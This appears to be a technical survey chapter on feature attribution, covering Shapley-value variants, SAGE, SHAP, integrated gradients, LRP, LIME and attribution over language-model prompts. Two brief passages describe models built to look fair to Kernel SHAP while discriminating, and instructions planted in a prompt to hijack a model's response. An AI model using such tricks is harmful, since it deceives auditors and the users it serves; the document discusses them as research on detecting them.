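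*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a small decision tree that predicts a risk score of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. If we knew only that a patient had one of the symptoms, we would expect a score of 40, because half of the patients with that symptom also have the other. For a patient with both, fever therefore adds 20 points if it is considered first and 40 if it is considered second, an average of 30. Cough also gets 30, and together they account for the 60 points between the average score and this patient's. When the researchers asked 34 people to divide these 60 points as they saw fit, an even split was the most common answer.

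Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of properties. One is consistency, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. An older method for trees lacks this property. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. The tree above splits on fever first, so this method gives fever 20 points and cough 40. Suppose a new tree adds 10 points for every patient with a cough and splits on cough first. Cough now matters more, but its attribution under the older method falls from 40 points to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues show that split-based importance is inconsistent in the same way.

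Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify for predictions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that it suits additive models but can make the scores uninformative for others. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each have a mean of zero. If either feature is missing, the expected prediction is 0, so whichever feature is added second gets credit for the whole prediction. Averaging over both orders gives each feature half. At the input (10, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and both features get 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one.

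### What the model outputs when a feature is missing

Most models need a complete row to make a prediction, so the analyst calculates v(S) by filling in the missing features many times and averaging the predictions. There are two main ways to choose the values.

The marginal version draws the missing features from the data regardless of the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version draws values that fit the known ones:

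v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the known values in the row, and X_rest for random values of the missing features. The choice between the marginal and conditional versions resembles the one between permutation importance and conditional importance, and both versions give the same result if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but because it is hard to calculate, they approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent.

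In the two-feature example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ predicts 3 at the input (1, 1), and its average prediction is 0. At a correlation of 0.9, someone who knows that one feature is 1 should expect the other to be 0.9. The payoffs are:

| Known features | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

In the marginal version, x₁ adds 2 and x₂ adds 1 whether they join first or second, so their attributions are 2 and 1. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 2.9 if it joins first but only 0.2 if it joins second, averaging 1.55. x₂ adds 2.8 or 0.1, averaging 1.45. Each feature gets about half of the credit because either one alone is almost enough to predict the output.

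Correlation does not always bring the conditional scores closer together. At the input (1, −1), where the features point in opposite directions, the marginal scores are 2 and −1, while the conditional scores are 3.35 and −2.35. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model with two standardized features and a correlation of ρ:

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

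The first term is the marginal score, and the second adjusts for correlation. The formula for φ₂ is the same with the indices swapped.

For the model f(x) = x₁, which does not use x₂, the marginal scores at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.9 are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the conditional version, x₂ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second, so its score is 0.45 and x₁ gets 0.55. The dummy axiom still holds, because it applies only to players who never change the payoff v, and x₂ changes v by providing information about x₁.

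### SAGE: accuracy as the payoff

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, use the same formula for a global score. In SAGE, the payoff of a coalition is the amount by which its features reduce the expected loss:

v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

Here f_S is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is its overall average prediction. Like permutation importance, SAGE needs the true outcomes, while SHAP needs only predictions.

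In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0, the SAGE values under squared error are 4 and 1. When the correlation is 0.9, the two features together reduce the loss by 8.6. In the conditional version, X₁ alone reduces it by 8.41 and X₂ alone by 7.84, so their SAGE values are 4.585 and 4.015. These are far higher than the LOCO scores, because LOCO measures only how much a feature reduces the loss when it is added after all the others. In the marginal version, the SAGE values are 5.8 and 2.8. For the two coins, SAGE splits the total reduction of 0.25 evenly, although neither coin reduces the loss by itself.

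Covert and colleagues prove that if the model is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, a feature's conditional SAGE value is the average information it adds about the outcome, I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S), over the coalitions S that it could join. Two features that determine each other always get the same value, even if the model uses only one of them. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* criticizes SAGE because a feature can gain importance just by being correlated with features that the model uses. Marginal SAGE avoids this problem.

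In practice, Covert and colleagues draw random orders of the features and fill in the missing ones from the marginal distribution. They acknowledge that using the marginal distribution makes the scores reflect the model's workings more and the information in the features less. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the software can calculate confidence intervals and stop sampling once the largest standard error is, for example, 1% of the range of the scores. These intervals account only for the error from this sampling. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that existing packages for conditional SAGE, including xplainfi, lack intervals with established coverage, and derives such intervals.

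### Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with every additional feature and exceeds a million at 20 features. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee designed to work with any model, uses a sample of them:

1. Draw coalitions at random, with a strong preference for very small and very large ones.
2. For each coalition, keep the row's values for the known features, fill in the others from training rows, and average the model's predictions.
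3. Fit a linear formula that predicts these averages from which features were known. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition with the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which means that the formula has to match them exactly, and this guarantees completeness. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, add that most of the matrix calculation in step 3 is the same for every row, so an analyst who explains many predictions needs to do it only once. Step 2 ignores the known features when it fills in the others, so Kernel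 SHAP estimates the marginal version.

Tree SHAP uses the structure of a decision tree to find the payoff of a coalition. It sends the row down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the row would take. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Repeating this for every coalition would take exponential time, so Lundberg and colleagues process all coalitions in one pass by tracking what proportion of them reaches each branch. They keep a separate count for each coalition size, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. This reduces the running time to polynomial. For a forest, additivity lets the software score each tree separately and combine the results.

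Weighting branches by training rows partly accounts for correlation but does not produce conditional Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues note that this weighting cannot credit a feature that no tree uses, because the trees contain no information about it. Tree SHAP has a second mode, which fills in missing features from a reference dataset and gives exact marginal Shapley values for that dataset.

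### The argument from intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee had used as an approximation, is the right definition. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Education may influence income in the world, or a third factor may influence both, but the model's output is determined by the entered numbers, and changing one of them leaves the others as they were. The effect of setting x₁ is therefore found by averaging the output over the usual values of x₂, whatever x₁ is. If x₂ shifts along with x₁, as in the conditional version, the score for x₁ includes some of the influence of x₂. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world.

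Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, taking the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal scores had much smaller errors. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the conditional version could not have done better. Aas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They treated conditional values as the truth and found that Kernel SHAP could be badly wrong when features are correlated.

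Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, object to using the axioms to justify any one version. The axioms single out one division of a given game, but there are many ways to turn a model into a game. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, yet the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that such scores could lead an auditor to believe a model uses a feature it ignores. They also show that estimating the conditional version from exact matches in the data can give all the features equal credit, whatever the model does. This happens when a row shares no feature value with any other row, because any one feature then identifies the row.

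Rozenfeld objects that the conditional version treats correlation as causation. If X₁ influences X₂, and x₁ therefore gets credit for everything it implies about x₂, the scores in the two-feature example would be 2.9 and 0.1. If X₂ influences X₁, they would be 0.2 and 2.8. The conditional scores of 1.55 and 1.45 are the averages of these two cases, which cannot both be true. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead use what the analyst knows about which features cause which. Rozenfeld's objection is decisive against reading conditional scores as effects, but has less force against reading them as measures of information.

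### Unrealistic inputs and hidden information

Defenders of the conditional version reply that the marginal one, like permutation importance, relies on the model's predictions for impossible rows, such as census entries that list the same person as "never married" and "husband".

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often this leads to wrong explanations. They simulated rows with 20 features, and in 99% of the rows the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were close to one of these values and the other fifteen were close to the other. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. The marginal scores failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers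 when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores failed far less often. The marginal calculation creates outliers because it fills in missing features from other rows, which mixes zeros and ones.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the people. Its global marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores were similar for both networks. The zero correctly describes how the retrained network responds to the entry for sex, but it is no more evidence of fairer predictions than deleting the column for sex would be.

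The marginal version can also fail to reveal that a model uses a feature. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP creates. The scores made these models look fair even though they used the protected attribute.

The conditional version has a different weakness, because its scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the data in the two-feature example also contain X₃, an exact copy of X₂. The model is still 2x₁ + x₂, so it doesn't use x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1) and a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores change from 1.55 and 1.45 to 1.10, 0.95 and 0.95. The score of x₁ falls by almost a third, although the model and its prediction are the same. The marginal scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the copy doesn't change the scores of x₁ and x₂. But the model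 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 4x₃ has marginal scores of 2, 5 and −4, even though it gives the same prediction as 2x₁ + x₂ on every row that can occur. Its conditional scores are still 1.10, 0.95 and 0.95. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a "catch-22".

Conditional scores are also harder to calculate, since every coalition requires its own conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues train a second network to predict the model's output from rows with some features masked. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables to estimate the expected predictions. With either method, an estimation error can be mistaken for a property of the model.

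Blöbaum and Minorics, who co-wrote the 2019 argument for the marginal version, later proposed a compromise with Taufiq in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). They accept that scores should not depend on predictions far from the data. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in missing features as the marginal version does but discards the rows that a classifier labels unrealistic. This protects the scores from the kind of manipulation that Slack and others demonstrated, but a feature that the model ignores may still get a nonzero score. For example, if the model is f(x) = x₁ and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, fixing x₂ at 1 makes low values of x₁ unrealistic. Discarding them raises the average prediction, so x₂ gets some credit.

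### Which question each version answers

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. The marginal version shows how the model's output depends on the values entered, while the conditional version shows how much someone who learns a feature's value should revise the prediction they expect, given how the features are related in the data.

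Chen and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their scores and set them to their means one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was expected, because in this kind of model the marginal score is exactly the change in the log odds from setting a feature to its mean. Still, the test shows that the conditional ranking would be a poor guide for someone who wants to change the model's output.

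In the second example, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments has little interest in which ones the model happened to select. The marginal ranking improved when the researchers switched to a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes.

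Frye and colleagues used survey data on drug use to confirm the link between conditional scores and information. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. The agreement depends on a good model, because conditional scores won't reflect a pattern that the model has missed.

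An auditor may need both marginal and conditional scores. If sex has a marginal score of zero and a large conditional score, the model does not respond to the entry for sex, but its predictions are still related to sex through other features that act as proxies. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor can also find such proxies by checking the correlations between features directly.

The name SHAP does not indicate which version an analyst has used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) asked analysts to rate several variants. The analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws every missing feature separately, which produces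 even more unrealistic rows than the ordinary marginal version.

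## Gradients, integrated gradients and local approximations

Shapley values take a lot of computation for inputs with many features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them in even a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the model, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A neural network allows a faster measurement, since one calculation gives the slope of its output with respect to every feature.

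### The gradient and the saliency map

The gradient at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xⱼ, one per feature. Each is like a coefficient in a linear model, but it describes the effect of only a very small change in that feature. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters, while computing this gradient means keeping the parameters fixed and differentiating the output with respect to the input. Both apply the chain rule backward through the layers, so a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every pixel in an image.

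For an image classifier, a saliency map uses brightness to show the size of the derivative of one class's score, such as "fireboat", with respect to each pixel. A slight change in intensity affects the score more at brighter pixels, but these are not necessarily the pixels that show the boat.

For the model 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (2, 1) at every input and at either correlation. When a function curves, the gradient predicts the effect of a change accurately only when the change is small. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so it predicts a rise of 0.02 when x increases by 0.01, close to the true rise of 0.0201. When x increases by 1, it predicts a rise of 2, but the true rise is 3.

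The gradient can also miss an effect. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x, 1), which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common building block that replaces negative inputs with 0. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The gradient is correct for small changes around 2 but misses this larger effect. Something similar can happen when a classifier's predicted probability is close to 1, because it can hardly rise any further.

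Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model, this score is the feature's term in the formula, but at x = 2 in the example the score is still 2 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, which makes saliency maps less speckled. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The common variant that averages absolute values has no such interpretation. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, but its maps look much the same after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

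### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the slopes on the way to the input instead of using only the slope at the end. It starts from a baseline input x′ and moves to x in a straight line:

x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

Over a tiny step along this line, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of the slope times the distance that the feature moves. Collecting the terms that belong to feature j gives its score:

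IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

This is the feature's total movement times its average slope along the path. Since the tiny steps add up to the whole change in the output, the scores satisfy completeness:

IG₁ + … + IG_d = f(x) − f(x′)

For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so the score is 1, the full change in the output. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the slopes are constant and the scores are 2 and 1, the same as the marginal Shapley values.

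Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. In the min(x, 1) example, five points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. With a single point at the input, it is 0, the same as gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of its target, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise comparing the sum with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two differ. This check detects errors in the integral but not a poor choice of baseline.

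Completeness also lets us add up scores for groups of features. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of one molecule's score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which only the baseline changes. The model is x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together. The slope for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which averages 0.5 along the path, so x₁ scores 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not change and scores 0. The slope for x₂ is 1 throughout, so x₂ scores 1. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the scores should sum to 1 in each case, and they pass the completeness check with either baseline.

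Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. An output near zero is not enough, because someone can alter a picture imperceptibly until the model's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture is the baseline, the importance scores may reflect the alteration.

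With a black baseline, the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero for every pixel that is black in the image, so such a pixel scores zero even if the network depends on it. Other options are to use a blurred copy of the image or the average image (a nearly uniform grey for ImageNet, a large photo collection) as the baseline, or to average the scores over many baselines from the training data. The path also matters, because the images along a straight line from the baseline to the input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the slopes there can be as unreliable as predictions for shuffled rows.

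### Passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output value, called relevance, backward through the network one layer at a time. Its basic rule divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions to its input. If a unit has a relevance of 9 and received contributions of 4 and 2 from two units, those units get 6 and 3. The total is the same at every layer, so the feature scores add up to the output. Variants of the rule add a small constant to avoid dividing by a number near zero, or give extra weight to positive contributions.

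LRP depends on how a network arrives at its output, and Sundararajan and colleagues object to this. They compare two networks that have the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) both networks output 1. In the first, the contributions to the last unit are 3 and −1, so the basic rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 if the constant takes no share. In the second, the contributions and the scores are both 2 and −1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP's standard rules are independent of the implementation for certain architectures, but these two networks show that this does not hold in general.

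### LIME: fitting a simple model near one input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no gradients and works with any model. This helps with random forests, whose predictions are constant within small regions and therefore have a slope of zero almost everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
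2. Make altered copies by removing random selections of words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its nearness to the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, using only a few parts so that the result is short enough to read.
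6. Take the coefficients as the attributions.

LIME's scores need not add up to the change in the prediction, unlike those from Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar formula with different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly even close to the input, and suggest reporting how well it fits. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for a prediction. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", scores for patches of the picture cannot explain the label.

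The slope of a local linear approximation can depend on the width of the neighbourhood used to fit it. For example, a straight line fitted to min(x, 1) around x = 2, using evenly spread points between 1 and 3, has a slope of 0 because the function is flat there. With points between 0 and 4, the slope is about 0.16. Both slopes are correct, but they describe different neighbourhoods.

In practice, a narrow neighbourhood can fail altogether. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained one prediction of a random forest trained on data about wines. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. The coefficients were zero because LIME makes its copies of the input first and only then uses the width to weight them. At 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the original input, and a constant fits a single point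 perfectly. The paper's remedy is to draw the copies from within the chosen width. As the width shrinks, the coefficients then approach the gradient, which for a random forest is again zero and useless.

By contrast, LIME's default settings for tables produce explanations that are hardly local. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the software divides each feature into four ranges with equal numbers of rows, then measures a copy's distance from the original by counting the features that fall in a different range. The default kernel width grows with the number of features, so by the paper's formula, a copy that differs in every feature still gets about half the weight of one that differs in none.

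For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), this default gives coefficients of about 3.7 and 1.8. Their ratio is right, but each measures the effect of having the feature in the top quarter of its values rather than elsewhere. The input (3, 3) falls in the same ranges and gets the same coefficients, although its prediction is three times as high. The correlation doesn't affect the coefficients, because the software samples each feature separately.

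Garreau and von Luxburg prove that this version of LIME gives coefficients proportional to those of a linear model and scores unused features at about zero. For other models, however, some widths reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns that an unlucky width can therefore drop a feature that is important to the prediction.

**Sampling.** LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different coefficients. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME. Copies far from the original input add to the problem because they take time to run but get almost no weight. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists many modified versions that address instability, poor fit or slowness, and notes that improving one can worsen another. Garreau and von Luxburg prove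 that the coefficients settle down with enough copies, but the values they settle on still depend on the width and the ranges. Agreement between repeated runs therefore doesn't show that the width was a good choice.

### What the methods share

Researchers compare these methods by the axioms they satisfy.

| Method | Scores add up | An unused feature scores zero | Networks with identical outputs get identical scores |
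|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, to the change from the baseline | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Yes, to the output | Not under every rule | Not always |
| LIME | No | Yes, apart from sampling noise | Yes, apart from sampling noise |
| Marginal Shapley values | Yes, to the change from the baseline | Yes | Yes |

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, explain why methods with different procedures often give similar answers. They assume completeness, linearity (Shapley's additivity axiom, applied to sums of models) and a score of zero for unused features. If a model uses only feature j, the other features must score zero, so completeness gives feature j the whole change in the output. Linearity then fixes the scores for any sum of such models. For example, every method that satisfies the three axioms must give x₁ a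 score of 2 and x₂ a score of 1 for the model 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The same applies to nonlinear models if each term involves only one feature, so these methods can differ only when the model contains interactions between features.

For smooth models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that integrated gradients scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder grows with the model's largest curvature, so the result is informative for nearly linear models but weak for strongly curved ones. The function min(x, 1) has unbounded curvature at its sharp corner. For inputs above 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives 1, while gradient × input gives 0.

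When features interact, the choice of path determines how the credit is split between them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds a fourth axiom, that no feature may score below zero if moving any feature towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth models, every method that satisfies all four axioms averages over paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients uses one straight path, while Shapley values with a single baseline average over all the paths that change one feature at a time. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature half. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with the same baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, and Shapley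 values again split it evenly.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats two interchangeable features alike. Later work found other such methods, whose paths follow the straight line only when the two features have equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that, among methods whose paths never double back, integrated gradients is the only one that also leaves the scores unchanged when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This result settles the choice of method only for someone who wants to use a single path.

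Small changes to one axiom can make the whole set contradictory, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau show:

- If the scores must add up to the output itself, with no baseline, a model that always outputs 5 has no solution. It uses no features, so all the scores are zero.
- If a feature must score zero wherever the model is flat around the input, x scores 0 in min(x, 1) at x = 2, but completeness requires 1.
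- If interchangeable features must score the same even when their values differ, x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1) requires 2 and 2, while the other axioms require 3 and 1.

Dropping an axiom altogether avoids the contradiction but loses the property it guaranteed. Without completeness, the plain gradient is allowed, even though it gives zero for the saturated function. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and a continuity condition, and build scores up from very simple models. One version scores a feature by the average prediction when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. If the model is f(x) = x₁ and both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, x₂ scores 0.5 even though the model doesn't use it. Keeping the axioms also has a drawback, since an impossibility theorem limits what complete and linear scores can reveal about how the output would change.

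## Scoring the words and sentences of a language model's prompt

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then adds one token to the text. Before scoring a prompt, an analyst has to decide which parts of it to treat as features, which number to treat as the output, and what replaces a part that is removed.

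### Choosing the unit, the output and the replacement

A feature can be a token, a sentence or a whole document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly scores sentences. When it scored single words on a reading-comprehension dataset, the scores predicted the effects of deletions less well. The paper suggests this may be because an answer can depend on many words at once, and because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) also favors sentences, because a token is ambiguous without the statement around it.

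The output is usually the log-probability of a fixed response. The model writes its response once, and the analyst then measures how probable the same response would be after a change to the prompt:

log P(response | prompt) = Σ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier response tokens)

To explain a single statement in the response, the analyst adds up only the terms for its tokens. The score measures what led the model to generate the statement, which may differ from what supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence the model misinterpreted can score high without supporting the response, and a supporting sentence can score low if the model had already learned the fact in training. Some commercial models return text without probabilities. For these, Rezaee and colleagues train a separate model on prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences go with a given response sentence.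 They describe this approach as observational rather than causal.

Deleting text can change the meaning of the remaining text. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a prompt states that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Other methods replace text with a mask token or a vector of zeros, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

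Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over possible replacements instead:

score = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown)]

The denominator averages the response's probability over every token that could fill the position, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the prompt. As with conditional importance, a predictable token scores low. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes the model rather than the score, which helps only people who can train their own model. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar input that marks missing information.

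### Two sentences that state the same fact

The simplest method deletes one word or sentence at a time and records how much the log-probability of the model's output falls, which takes one run of the model per deletion. Gradient × input requires less computation because it takes a single backward pass. Each token enters the network as a vector of numbers, its embedding. The method multiplies each number by the gradient of the output's log-probability with respect to that number, and the token's score is the sum of these products.

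Both methods start from the full prompt, which is a weakness when the prompt repeats information. Suppose a prompt asks for the day of a meeting and contains sentence A, "The meeting is on Tuesday", and sentence B, "Tuesday is the day of the meeting". The log-probabilities in the second column are invented.

| Sentences kept | Log-probability of "Tuesday" | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.1 | 0.9 |
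| A only | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| B only | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Neither | −4.1 | −3.1 |

The model answers "Tuesday" about 90% of the time if the prompt contains at least one of the two sentences, but less than 2% of the time if both are deleted, when it names another day instead. Deleting only one sentence doesn't change the probability of "Tuesday", so each sentence scores 0, although together they determine the answer. LOCO scores of correlated features are too low for a similar reason.

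If a and b are +1 when a sentence is present and −1 when it is missing, the second column is exactly

−1.1 + a + b − ab

A linear formula cannot include the last term. Fitted to all four rows, it is −1.1 + a + b, so adding either sentence raises its prediction by 2. These increases are also the Shapley values, and they correctly add up to the joint effect of 4. But the formula predicts that removing only one sentence from the full prompt lowers the log-probability by 2, when in fact the log-probability stays the same. For the full prompt, it predicts a log-probability of 0.9, which is impossible because it implies a probability above 1.

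### Fitting formulas to random deletions

ContextCite fits a linear formula of this kind to prompts with many sentences. It is essentially LIME with equal weight on every altered copy. It makes each copy by deleting each sentence with probability one half. The formula predicts log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response, because this quantity has no upper or lower limit. The fit uses the LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

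In one example, 32 runs were enough to score a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would take 98 runs. So few runs can be enough because a response often depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the response depends on, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives, including single deletions and the size of the gradient. Another alternative, which used attention (the weights with which the model draws on earlier tokens), came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi. They also planted instructions in the context to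 hijack the response. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. They expect the linear formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on a few deletions left out of the fit.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing product terms. In its example review, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods without interactions give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the sentiment comes from the combination, and masking "never" makes the review negative. Trying every combination is impossible for long prompts, since 1,000 words form about 166 million groups of three. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to mask, so that the pattern of changes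 in the output identifies the words in each important group.

For long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random masks up to about 20% better than methods that don't model interactions. One test used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are an awkward standard for judging interactions because they list the necessary sentences without showing how they interact.

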